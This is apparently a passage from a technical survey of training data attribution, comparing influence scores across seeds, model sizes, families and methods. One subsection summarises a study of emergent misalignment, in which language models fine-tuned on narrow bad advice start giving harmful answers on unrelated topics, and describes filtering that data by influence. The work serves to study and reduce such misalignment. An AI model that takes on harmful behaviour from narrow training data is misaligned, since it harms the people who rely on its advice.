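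Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect influence in a language model. They took 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records, each with four copies in which one random token was replaced. They trained GPT-Neo 1.3B separately on each of 1,000 random halves of these 1,500 records. A record's self-influence is the average drop in the loss on that record when the training half includes it.

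| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

The model reproduced the near-duplicated records far better, although each version had only about a third as much influence on itself. An example can therefore have a low self-influence score even when the model has learned its content well.

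If any one of the five versions were enough, a given version would matter only when the training half contained none of the others. This happens one time in sixteen, so the version's self-influence would be about 6 per cent of a unique record's. The actual ratio is 35 per cent, so additional versions still helped.

Near-duplicates can also have almost equal scores. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found an image with a self-influence of 0.6680 and another, visibly a near-duplicate, whose influence on the first was 0.6681. Both scores are averages over many models, so they do not show how any single run divides influence between the two images, but a ranking that depends on a difference of 0.0001 is very unlikely to be stable from run to run.

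A hypothetical case shows how much this could lower an influence correlation. Among 100 training examples, ten pairs of duplicates matter for a test prediction and the other 80 examples do not. In each run, one member of every pair, chosen at random, gets a score of 1 and its partner gets 0. The expected correlation between two runs is about 0.44, even though both runs depend on the same information. Adding the scores within each pair raises the correlation to 1. So if duplicates cause a disagreement, scores for groups of similar examples should agree much better than scores for single examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* found a modest rise in stability after grouping related tasks, which is consistent with this.

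### Removing groups instead of single examples

Researchers now mostly test attribution by removing groups of examples, which makes the effects easier to detect. If the effects of single examples add up, removing $k$ examples that all help a prediction has $k$ times their average effect, while the noise from retraining stays about the same. In a random group, helpful and harmful examples partly cancel, so the total effect typically grows only like $\sqrt k$. Removing a random group of 4,096 would still typically have about 64 times the effect of removing one example. *RL-IF* (2026) uses groups of this size in reinforcement learning, where the signal from single samples is extremely weak.

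The usual retraining test is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, add up the influence scores in each subset to predict how a model trained on it would behave, then train those models and correlate the predictions with the results. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version in which several models are trained on each subset with different seeds and their outcomes are averaged. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that the score drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example, and suggests that the retraining result itself is then hard to measure.

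Even group effects can be noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) divides the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance from changing the subset. For a typical test example, the ratio was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. These ratios imply that the results of two independent sets of retraining runs on the same subsets, with no attribution method involved, would have a correlation of about 0.23 for ResNet-9, 0.72 for GPT-2 and 0.84 for BERT.

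A low influence correlation between image classifiers is therefore less surprising, since the retraining results themselves would agree only weakly. Noise also makes estimators look worse than they are. If researchers trained once per subset, a perfect attribution method would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the ResNet-9 results, although Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this. The language models may be less noisy because fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, so less of the training is random.

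With enough runs, single-example effects become measurable too. Wang and colleagues argue that leave-one-out effects should be averaged over training randomness, like the average effect of a treatment in a medical trial. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GPT2-small with 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 more, each without one of 50 randomly chosen sequences, for 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights, data order and batches, so most of the noise cancelled. The researchers also averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models.

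The Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF, a compressed form of influence function, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. These correlations are much higher than the near-zero rank correlations Bae and colleagues found for retraining from initial weights, although the networks and data also differ. The improvement suggests that noise explains part of the earlier failures. But averaging over seeds also removes whatever is particular to one run, so the result cannot show whether two individual models depend on different sequences.

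Li and colleagues also removed groups from the full set of 232,585 text blocks. For each of ten test passages, they deleted the blocks with the highest or the lowest LoRIF scores and retrained with three seeds. The table gives the average change in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the passage better:

| Blocks removed | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
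| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortens training, so the changes do not depend only on which blocks were removed. Comparing the two columns avoids this problem because both deletions in a row shorten training equally. The scores clearly separated helpful from harmful data, even for 128 blocks, and the same rankings worked on average across three seeds. So a ranking can be useful for new training runs even if the order of individual examples within it is unreliable.

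Bae and colleagues found that both the linearisation error and the warm-start gap grew as they removed a larger share of the data. Redundancy among the removed examples also makes the sum of their individual scores a less accurate estimate of their joint effect. The group therefore has to be large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise but small enough for the approximation to hold.

None of these experiments removes the examples that one model ranks highest and then retrains a second model that ranks them low. Such a test could separate the explanations more directly. An experimenter could retrain both models without model $A$'s top-ranked group, and separately without model $B$'s, keeping each model's initial weights and varying the data order. If removing a model's own top group harms it more than removing the other model's, the models depend on different data. If removing either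 group harms both models equally, the rankings differ without a matching difference in dependence, perhaps because the groups contain interchangeable examples. If removing either group does no more harm than removing a random group of the same size, the estimator has failed to identify influential examples.

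## Comparisons across model families and sizes

Two runs of one model differ only by chance, but models of different sizes or from different developers also differ in capacity, design and often earlier training. Their influence scores for single examples usually agree even less than those from two runs of one model. But changing the whole training dataset often affects models of very different sizes in nearly the same way.

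### Changing the whole training dataset

The strongest evidence for agreement comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), which tests whether a small "proxy" model can show how a change in training data would affect a large one. The large language model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies started at about 40 million. Khaddaj et al. trained models of each size separately on ten datasets. Six were natural sources, such as books, Wikipedia and Markdown files. Algorithms selected the other four from web text, including one made up of the text predicted to hurt performance most.

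They then measured every model's loss on six test sets. For a test set $T$ and training datasets $D_1,\dots,D_{10}$, they computed

$$\operatorname{corr}_j\big(L_{\text{small}}(D_j,T),\,L_{\text{large}}(D_j,T)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{small}}(D_j,T)$ is the loss on $T$ of a small model trained on $D_j$. A high correlation means that the datasets that help the small model also help the large one. The losses come from real training, so no attribution method is involved and there is no estimator error. But each of the ten points is a whole dataset, and the result does not directly concern single examples.

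The losses of proxies with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with the large model's. These proxies took 175 times less computation to train, because they had about 13 times fewer parameters and Khaddaj and colleagues reduced the amount of training text in proportion. The smallest proxies took 370 times less computation. Their losses still correlated highly with the large model's on four test sets, but less well on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

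Some small models did no better than guessing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, yet their losses still rose and fell closely with the large model's when the training dataset changed. These models give different answers but respond similarly to changes in their data, which is the reverse of the Rashomon effect in influence. This can happen because loss can improve well before the model's top choice becomes correct.

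A correlation over ten points can depend heavily on one of them. If two models' losses were unrelated on nine datasets, but a tenth raised both by ten standard deviations, the correlation would be about 0.91. A dataset of only Markdown files, or of deliberately unhelpful text, could plausibly have a similar effect. So high correlations over such varied datasets do not guarantee that small models can correctly rank datasets that resemble each other.

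Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that small runs are sometimes an unreliable guide to choosing training data for larger models. They compared 23 "recipes" for mixing, filtering and deduplicating training text. The ranking from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained at a standard learning rate differed greatly from the ranking from Pythia-1B, which was about eight times larger and tuned separately for each recipe. Even at one model size, the DCLM dataset beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one.

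They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss on a dataset, $g_v$ the gradient of the validation loss and $H_v$ its Hessian. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the validation loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_v^\top g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top H_v\,g.$$

The first term is the gradient dot product, applied to a dataset instead of one example. The second grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset 1 has $g_v^\top g=1$ and $g^\top H_vg=10$, while dataset 2 has 0.9 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0095 with dataset 1 and by 0.0089 with dataset 2, so dataset 1 is better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.05 with dataset 1 and by 0.08 with dataset 2, so dataset 2 is better.

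When Wang and colleagues trained the small model with a tiny learning rate, so that the first term dominated, the rank correlation between its ordering of datasets and the tuned larger model's rose above 0.95. The ordering can therefore be stable across model sizes, but measuring it with a small model requires suitable training settings.

### From datasets to single examples

Khaddaj and colleagues also made a finer comparison, keeping the ten training datasets but measuring the loss on individual test items instead of the average over a test set. The small and large models' losses correlated highly for the great majority of HellaSwag items, but less strongly for many SQuAD items. An average over a test set can therefore hide disagreement between models on particular items.

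In a second experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues made smaller changes to the training data. They used CIFAR-10 to train two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with one version eight times as wide as the other. For each of four test images, they removed up to 10 per cent of the training images, drawn at random, from those with the highest or lowest influence scores, or from those most or least similar to the test image. In other runs they removed 25 to 75 per cent of the training images in the test image's class. They averaged eight networks for each version of the data and found a roughly linear relationship between the narrow and wide networks' margins (how strongly they favoured the correct class).

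This is closer to influence in the usual sense, but it involves up to 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. The sample is also small, with only four test images.

In their third comparison, they used TRAK to compute influence scores for single training images from networks of many widths, then tested how well each set of scores predicted the results of retraining the largest network. On ImageNet, the linear datamodelling score was 0.21 when the influence scores came from the largest network itself, and it never fell below 0.19, even when they came from a network 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

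As with different seeds, nearly equal accuracy does not show that two sets of scores are alike. Khaddaj and colleagues report better evidence of similarity, a large overlap between the images ranked most helpful or most harmful at different network sizes. But they averaged TRAK scores over eight networks of each width, so the overlap between two individual networks could be smaller.

Architecture may affect attribution scores more than size does. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how outsiders could attribute the outputs of a model they can't inspect. One option is to train a proxy on the same data and compute scores from the proxy. Proxies from the target model's architecture family approximated its scores well, even when their capacity differed, but proxies with a randomly chosen, mismatched architecture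 did not.

The failure persisted when Zhang and colleagues used distillation, which trains the proxy to imitate the target's outputs. This is directly relevant to the Rashomon effect because training one model to match the other's predictions did not give them the same influential examples. However, distillation rarely makes outputs identical, so differences in predictions could still explain some of the disagreement.

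Zhang and colleagues also found that even untrained networks gave informative scores. Some agreement between models of the same architecture may therefore come from how that architecture compares inputs before any training.

### Harmful advice in eleven language models

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared influence scores for individual training examples across 11 language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers about one narrow subject starts to give harmful answers about unrelated ones. They trained the models on 5,900 examples from each of three existing datasets of bad advice, about cars, careers and education. The models came from three families: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 and 3 (1.5 to 14 billion), and Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion).

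Paulo and colleagues trained each model for one pass through a dataset, updating only small added matrices called low-rank adapters. Each model then answered 44 questions ten times each, on topics from marital trouble to chest pain. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated how well each answer matched human values on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

Their influence scores estimate a training example's effect on this general behaviour instead of on the loss for one test example. For each question, they subtracted the average rating from each answer's rating and weighted the answer's gradient by the result. They then summed the weighted gradients to get one direction for the behaviour. Harmful and harmless answers had opposite signs in this sum, so features common to all answers, such as being written in English, cancelled out. A training example's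 score depends on the cosine between its gradient and this direction.

They first checked on OLMo that the influence scores predicted the results of retraining. When OLMo was trained on all the bad career advice, about 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20 per cent with the highest influence lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55 per cent. They computed these scores with EK-FAC, an approximation to the influence function that includes the Hessian. Gradient cosine predicted the results nearly as well and is much faster, so they used it to compare models.

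The Spearman correlations between models depended on the subject of the advice:

| Comparison | Correlation of influence scores |
|---|---|
| Same model, different seeds | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Different models, car advice | mostly 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Different models, career advice | often positive, but near zero or negative for several pairs |
| Different models, educational advice | from moderate to negative, lowest for pairs with small Llama models |

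Runs of one model with different seeds correlate at about 0.8, compared with 0.4 for OLMo and Qwen, so chance differences between runs cannot account for most of the disagreement between the two models. Shared pretrained weights may be one reason this seed baseline is so far above the near-zero figures from 2021.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that the top fifths of two lists shared about 65 per cent of their examples. At 0.5 they would share about 44 per cent, and at 0.3 about a third, compared with 20 per cent by chance. So two models' scores can be moderately correlated over the whole list even when most of the examples at the top are different.

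The negative correlations need a different explanation from the low positive ones, because independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero but not below it. If the examples are roughly independent, two unrelated lists of 5,900 scores would rarely have a correlation further from zero than about 0.03 by chance. A clearly negative correlation therefore means that some property of the examples raises their scores in one model and lowers them in the other.

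Part of that difference could come from the behaviour being scored. Paulo and colleagues computed the behaviour's direction using answers from the misaligned model itself, so the scores for OLMo and Llama each describe that model's own harmful answers. If one model mostly gave reckless medical advice and another mostly expressed contempt for humans, different training examples might promote each kind of answer. Within OLMo, scores built from one category of question worked reasonably well for the other categories, which suggests this effect is modest there. Paulo and colleagues did not report the same check for pairs of models.

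All 11 models became more misaligned on all three datasets, but their rates of misaligned answers varied substantially. Even two models with the same rate could give harmful answers to different questions. Paulo and colleagues also did not measure whether the models' representations were similar. Their experiment therefore compares models that acquired the same broad behaviour, which is a looser condition than making the same predictions and having similar representations.

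### Filtering one model's data with another model's scores

Low correlations alone cannot show which list is right, and Paulo and colleagues warn that such correlations might mislead because nobody knows each example's true influence. They therefore retrained models on data filtered with other models' scores, which is close to the exchange test proposed at the end of the previous section. They trained 12 times on each filtered dataset, once for each combination of four sets of initial adapter weights and three data orders.

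OLMo's own scores generally worked best for OLMo. Removing the examples they ranked highest lowered misalignment more than removing those ranked highest by scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the examples they ranked lowest raised it the most. With most other models' scores, removing the top examples still gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the bottom ones, but the gap was smaller.

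Like OLMo, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each generally did best when their data was filtered with their own scores. Real differences in which examples drive misalignment would produce this pattern, but differences in the quality of the scores could not easily do so. If OLMo's gradients simply gave better scores, those scores should also have been the best ones for filtering the other models' data.

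Noise is also an unlikely explanation, since the advantage of a model's own scores persists in results averaged over 12 runs. So at least part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Errors in the influence estimates could still explain another part, because the retraining tests show only that groups of high-scoring and low-scoring examples have different effects, not that the examples within each group are ranked correctly.

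Transfer was not symmetric. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model worked best on the 7-billion one, while scores from the 7-billion model worked best on the 3-billion one. Even in its best case, the 14-billion model's scores produced only about half the gap that the target's own scores did. An influence correlation can't show the asymmetry, because the correlation between models $A$ and $B$ is the same in both directions. The effect of filtering depends on how well $A$'s scores match the true effects in $B$, which may differ from how well $B$'s scores match the true effects in $A$.

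Models of the same family had no clear advantage either. For Qwen and Llama models, the best outside scores sometimes came from a model of a different family and size. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because they compared broad architectures, such as transformers and residual networks, while OLMo, Qwen and Llama are all transformers with different pretraining.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that different kinds of attribution method show low overall agreement with each other, and that the level of agreement is consistent across seven models from three families. The models could still differ in which training examples they depend on.

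Paulo and colleagues could not explain why particular examples mattered. OLMo's most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but filtering by these qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. Similarity of content may not explain much either. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) compares whole fine-tuning datasets and finds a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.112) between a dataset's semantic similarity to a test and the average improvement on that test.

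### Finding the features behind a disagreement

A method by Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, uses disagreement about training examples to find out what two kinds of model have learned differently. It compares training procedures rather than individual models. The first step is to fit a datamodel for each test image, which is a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image from the list of training images it saw:

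$$\mathbb E[f(x,S')]\approx\theta_x^\top\mathbf 1_{S'}.$$

Here $S'$ is a subset of the training data, and $f(x,S')$ is the margin on test image $x$ after training on $S'$. The vector $\mathbf 1_{S'}$ has a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for the rest. Each weight in $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training image contributes to the margin on $x$. Shah and colleagues fitted these weights to the results of at least 50,000 networks per procedure, each trained on a random half of the data.

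The formula describes an average over many runs, so differences between seeds largely cancel. The entries also mean the same thing for every procedure, so the tenth is always the weight of the tenth training image, even if one model is a neural network and the other a decision tree.

Next, Shah and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 and remove the part that the two procedures share:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus2)}=\theta^{(1)}-\big(\theta^{(1)\top}\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}.$$

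Suppose three training images show an ordinary spider, a spider on a web and a close-up of a spider. For one test image, procedure 1 gives them weights $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and procedure 2 gives them $(0.8,0,0.6)$. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.64, and subtracting 0.64 times procedure 2's weights from procedure 1's leaves a remainder of $(0.288,0.6,-0.384)$. The remainder's largest entry is for the spider on a web, although the ordinary spider has the largest weight under both procedures.

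They then collect these remainders for all test images and use principal component analysis to find directions that recur. Each direction $u$ is a weighted combination of training images. To check that it really separates the procedures, they compute

$$\Delta(u)=\lVert\Theta^{(1)}u\rVert^2-\lVert\Theta^{(2)}u\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ are the datamodels of all the test images. A large positive value means that reweighting the training data along $u$ would affect procedure 1 much more than procedure 2, provided the linear formula is accurate.

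A person then looks at the test images most closely aligned with the direction and guesses what they have in common. In one case, they all showed spiders on webs. The guess is tested by adding the feature to other images and measuring the change in the networks' confidence. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Feature added | Class | Networks that responded more | Networks that responded less |
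|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11, with data augmentation | +1, without it |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14, with data augmentation | +2, without it |
| Yellow patch | Land bird | +12, trained from scratch | −4, pretrained |
| Human face | Land bird | +4, pretrained | −1, trained from scratch |
| High-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7, low learning rate and large batches | +2, high learning rate and small batches |

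Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. The last test, adding the feature, matters most for this method because a person can see a pattern in almost any group of pictures. Without relying on the attribution scores, it shows whether the feature changes the networks' answers.

The procedures were not equally accurate, so their models do not belong to one Rashomon set. On the bird images, for example, pretrained networks got about 89 per cent right and networks trained from scratch about 64 per cent. But Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images on which both procedures most often gave the same prediction. Four of the six directions they examined barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 to the originals. The other two came from the bird images and had similarities of 0.977 and 0.740. Models that usually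 choose the same class can therefore still depend on different training images in a way that corresponds to a recognisable feature, although their predicted probabilities could also differ.

The average cosine similarity of datamodels also measures how similarly networks from two training procedures depend on their training data overall. On the bird images, pretrained ResNet-50s were more similar to smaller pretrained ResNet-18s than to ResNet-50s trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a high learning rate and small batches were more similar to narrower networks trained the same way than to networks of the same width trained with a low learning rate and large batches. In both comparisons, the training procedure affected the dependence on data more than size did.

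The main obstacle is the amount of computation, though comparisons can use fewer runs than the original experiments did. The datamodels for the bird images still had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 to the originals when they were estimated from a tenth as many networks. *TRAK* (2023) uses TRAK scores to repeat the comparison of networks trained with and without data augmentation, with about a hundredth of the computation.

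ModelDiff cannot explain differences between two seeds of the same training procedure, because both have the same datamodel by definition. But a version of it might help with the harmful advice if Paulo and colleagues' scores were computed separately for each of the 44 questions. The same subtraction could then identify examples that matter for OLMo but not for Llama, and retraining could test the effect of any feature those examples share.

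### Why large changes produce more agreement

High agreement on datasets is compatible with low agreement on examples, because averaging can bring out a shared effect that is too small to see in any single example. Suppose that 1 per cent of the variance in examples' effects depends on which dataset they come from, and that this part is the same in two models. The other 99 per cent is unrelated between models and from one example to the next. The correlation over single examples is then 0.01. But if each dataset contains $n$ examples, the correlation between the models' average effects per dataset is

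$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/n},$$

which is 0.91 for 1,000 examples and 0.99 for 10,000. The real effects of examples do not simply add up, but the same principle applies when they do so only roughly.

Averaging does not remove differences that have the same sign across a whole dataset. For instance, if a small model cannot learn to find answers in a passage, every example that teaches this skill will help the large model more than the small one. This could be why the smallest proxies did worse on the question-answering tests, although Khaddaj and colleagues did not establish the cause.

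The datasets in their experiment were also more varied, ranging from books to Markdown files, whereas Paulo and colleagues ranked thousands of examples that were all bad advice on one subject. Greater variety can raise a correlation without any change in how the models treat similar examples.

Another experiment by Paulo and colleagues suggests how large this effect could be. They trained OLMo on equal amounts of good and bad advice and computed influence with EK-FAC. A randomly chosen piece of bad advice scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of good advice about 92 per cent of the time. This would happen if the scores for each kind were normally distributed, with means about two standard deviations apart. Suppose a second model separated the two kinds equally well, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.3 within each kind. Their correlation over the mixed dataset would be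 0.65, more than double, although the models would be no closer to agreeing on which bad advice mattered most.

The same reasoning explains why small models may be useful for choosing between very different sources of text but unreliable for choosing between two versions of one source, as Wang and colleagues found. Adding up influence scores within groups of similar examples, as with near-duplicates, would connect the two kinds of evidence. If these totals correlated between models much more strongly than totals for random groups of the same size, the models would depend on similar kinds of advice but on different examples of each kind. If the correlations stayed low or negative, the models would differ in the kinds of advice that affect them.

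## Several attribution methods applied to the same model

The comparisons so far mostly used the same attribution method on different models. When researchers apply different methods to one trained model, the rankings of training examples also differ, sometimes completely. Researchers comparing two models can therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

### An early comparison on BERT

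Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of sentences (SST) and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). For each of 100 test examples, they scored 500 training examples with several methods and correlated the rankings. Influence functions and the gradient dot product ranked examples similarly. Rankings based on the similarity of BERT's representations correlated only modestly with the gradient-based rankings.

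Influence functions closely matched gradient dot products, whereas in the small image networks of 2021 the Hessian completely changed how stable the scores were. The solver may be one reason for the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a large scaling factor to help it converge. This makes the solver's steps smaller, which adds damping unless it runs for longer.

They also removed the top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test examples, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted:

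| Ranking method | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Representation distance | −0.54 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Influence function | −0.53 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.53 | −0.03 | −0.28 |

On SST, all four methods ranked examples differently but found groups with nearly the same effect, perhaps because the groups contained interchangeable examples. On MNLI, representation distance did best with 50 removals, and the gradient dot product and influence functions did best with 500.

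Normalisation mattered at least as much as the choice between gradients and representations. When the test sentence was also in the SST training set, cosine similarity ranked it first every time using representations and 95.9 per cent of the time using gradients. The unnormalised dot product ranked it first 0.73 per cent of the time using representations and 0.01 per cent using gradients. As in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, a few training examples with very large gradients filled the top of the unnormalised rankings.

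### Twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models

Schoenegger and Roth ran a much larger comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied 12 methods to 1,000 documents. The methods use four sources of information:

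| Source | Methods |
|---|---|
| Loss gradients | Raw; scaled to length 1; adjusted as in the Adam optimiser; adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| The model's internal states | Final-layer state at the last token; average final-layer state; summary of attention patterns |
| Embeddings from another model | Two separate text-embedding models |
| Word overlap | BM25 (a standard search formula); TF-IDF (overlap weighted by word rarity); Jaccard (share of words in common) |

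They compared each pair of methods in three ways. One, representational alignment, is the CKA between the vectors that the two methods assign to the same documents, such as a model's loss gradients and the vectors from an external embedding model. Other work on the Rashomon effect usually uses CKA to compare the activations of two trained networks. Here there is only one trained network, so a low value does not mean that two models represent their inputs differently.

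"Functional alignment" is the Spearman correlation between the two methods' full lists of scores for a test example, averaged over test examples. "Cross-method predictability" measures how well the difference between one method's scores for two documents predicts which document the other method ranks higher. For each test example, Schoenegger and Roth drw 2,000 random pairs of documents, fitted a logistic regression on 80 per cent of them and measured its accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give 0.5.

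Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods that used the same source, but the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients reached only 0.56 on the general instructions and 11 to 20 points more on the other tasks. Among pairs with different sources, only those that combined word overlap with external embeddings exceeded 0.65. CKA was also high among the gradient methods and between the two embedding models, but low between most methods with different sources. Rank correlations were weaker, with clearly high values only between the two embedding models and negligible ones between gradients and embeddings.

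Individual cases suggest why the sources give different results. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the five nearest documents under four of the methods. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Raw gradients and internal states sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date. These refusals and statements share little vocabulary or subject matter but teach a similar kind of fixed response.

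### When pairwise rankings agree but correlations are near zero

Hessian-adjusted gradients had high CKA and high predictability with the other gradient methods but negligible rank correlation, which seems contradictory. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

However, a rank correlation can itself be calculated from pairs. If two methods put a share $a$ of all pairs in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation is $\tau=2a-1$. The logistic regression has a single weight and no intercept, so in effect it either keeps the first method's order for every pair or reverses it for every pair. Its accuracy is therefore approximately

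$$\max(a,\,1-a)=\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.65 to about 0.3 or −0.3. A single test example therefore cannot have both a high accuracy and a near-zero correlation. But average accuracy can be high while the average correlation is near zero if the two methods rank documents in similar orders for some test examples and in opposite orders for others. In the extreme case, half the test examples have a correlation of 1 and half have −1, so the average correlation is 0 but the accuracy is 100 per cent.

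Therefore, even when one method's scores can be used to predict another's accurately, the first method may not be a safe substitute for the second. The user would also need to know when to reverse the ranking, which the regression learned from the second method's scores.

The high CKA may partly come from the approximation to the Hessian. As Schoenegger and Roth write it, the formula shrinks each direction of a gradient by some fraction, and these fractions add up to less than 1, so it can shrink at most one direction by more than half. An accurate inverse with little damping can change the relative weight of two directions a hundredfold, so it might produce vectors much less similar to the raw gradients.

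### Was the pattern stable?

For every model and task, Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree that joined the most closely aligned ones first. They compared trees by correlating the levels at which each pair of methods joined. Averaged over changes of both model and task, the correlation was 0.80 for trees based on CKA, 0.71 for those based on Spearman correlation and 0.79 for those based on predictability.

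Changing the task affected the pattern more than changing the base model did. When only the base model changed, trees based on Spearman correlation had average correlations with each other of 0.74 to 0.95, depending on the task. When only the task changed, the range was 0.71 to 0.79. CKA was a poor predictor of agreement between scores, even on one model. The average correlation between trees based on CKA and trees based on Spearman correlation was 0.05.

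Some of the stability across base models is automatic, because the three word-overlap methods and the two external embedding models do not use the fine-tuned model. Ten of the 66 pairs of methods match two of these five with each other, so their alignment can change only with the choice of documents.

A similar correlation between methods in two models does not mean that the models assign similar influence to training examples. Gradient cosine and BM25 could have a correlation of 0.1 in both Qwen and Llama even if the two models' gradient cosine scores were unrelated to each other. The fine-tuning settings list only one seed, so the experiment cannot show whether changing the method alters a ranking more than retraining the same model does.

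### Similar examples and causal examples

Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. Some measure how similarly the trained model represents a training example and an output, while others estimate whether the example caused the output, meaning that a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence.

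In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be interpretable. It retrieves training passages that resemble its output. They call this retrieval a proxy for influence but "do not claim training influence", since that would require estimating what retraining would do.

Even similarity is measured only indirectly in the finished system, because the search index holds embeddings from a different model and a small trained network converts Steerling's representations into that model's space. In a test with passages from the index itself, the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the search works, but it doesn't show whether the passages it finds affected the output.

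*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) writes the influence score as the product of a loss term for the training example, a loss term for the test example, and the similarity between the two examples. Suppose the loss terms are residuals, the test example's residual is 0.5, and three training examples each have a similarity of 0.9 to it. If the training examples' residuals are 0.5, 0.01 and −0.5, their influence scores are 0.225, 0.0045 and −0.225. All three are equally similar to the test example, but the first is helpful, the second has almost no influence because the model already fits it well, and the third is harmful.

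In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that stated the fact, then averaged the scores over all the facts. They also trained the model for one extra step on each of the top ten sentences separately and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

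| Method | Average of 1/rank | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| External embeddings | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |

TrackStar, the paper's own method, compares normalised gradients after correcting for curvature. It was worse than BM25 at finding sentences that stated a given fact, but the sentences it found raised the probability of that fact more than twice as much. Even sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 per cent. Many of the influential passages merely mentioned one of the names in the fact or made a common answer more likely.

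This test favours gradient methods, because a gradient dot product predicts the effect of one extra training step on a passage rather than the effect of never having trained on it. But the test still shows that a passage can be relevant to an answer without changing it much.

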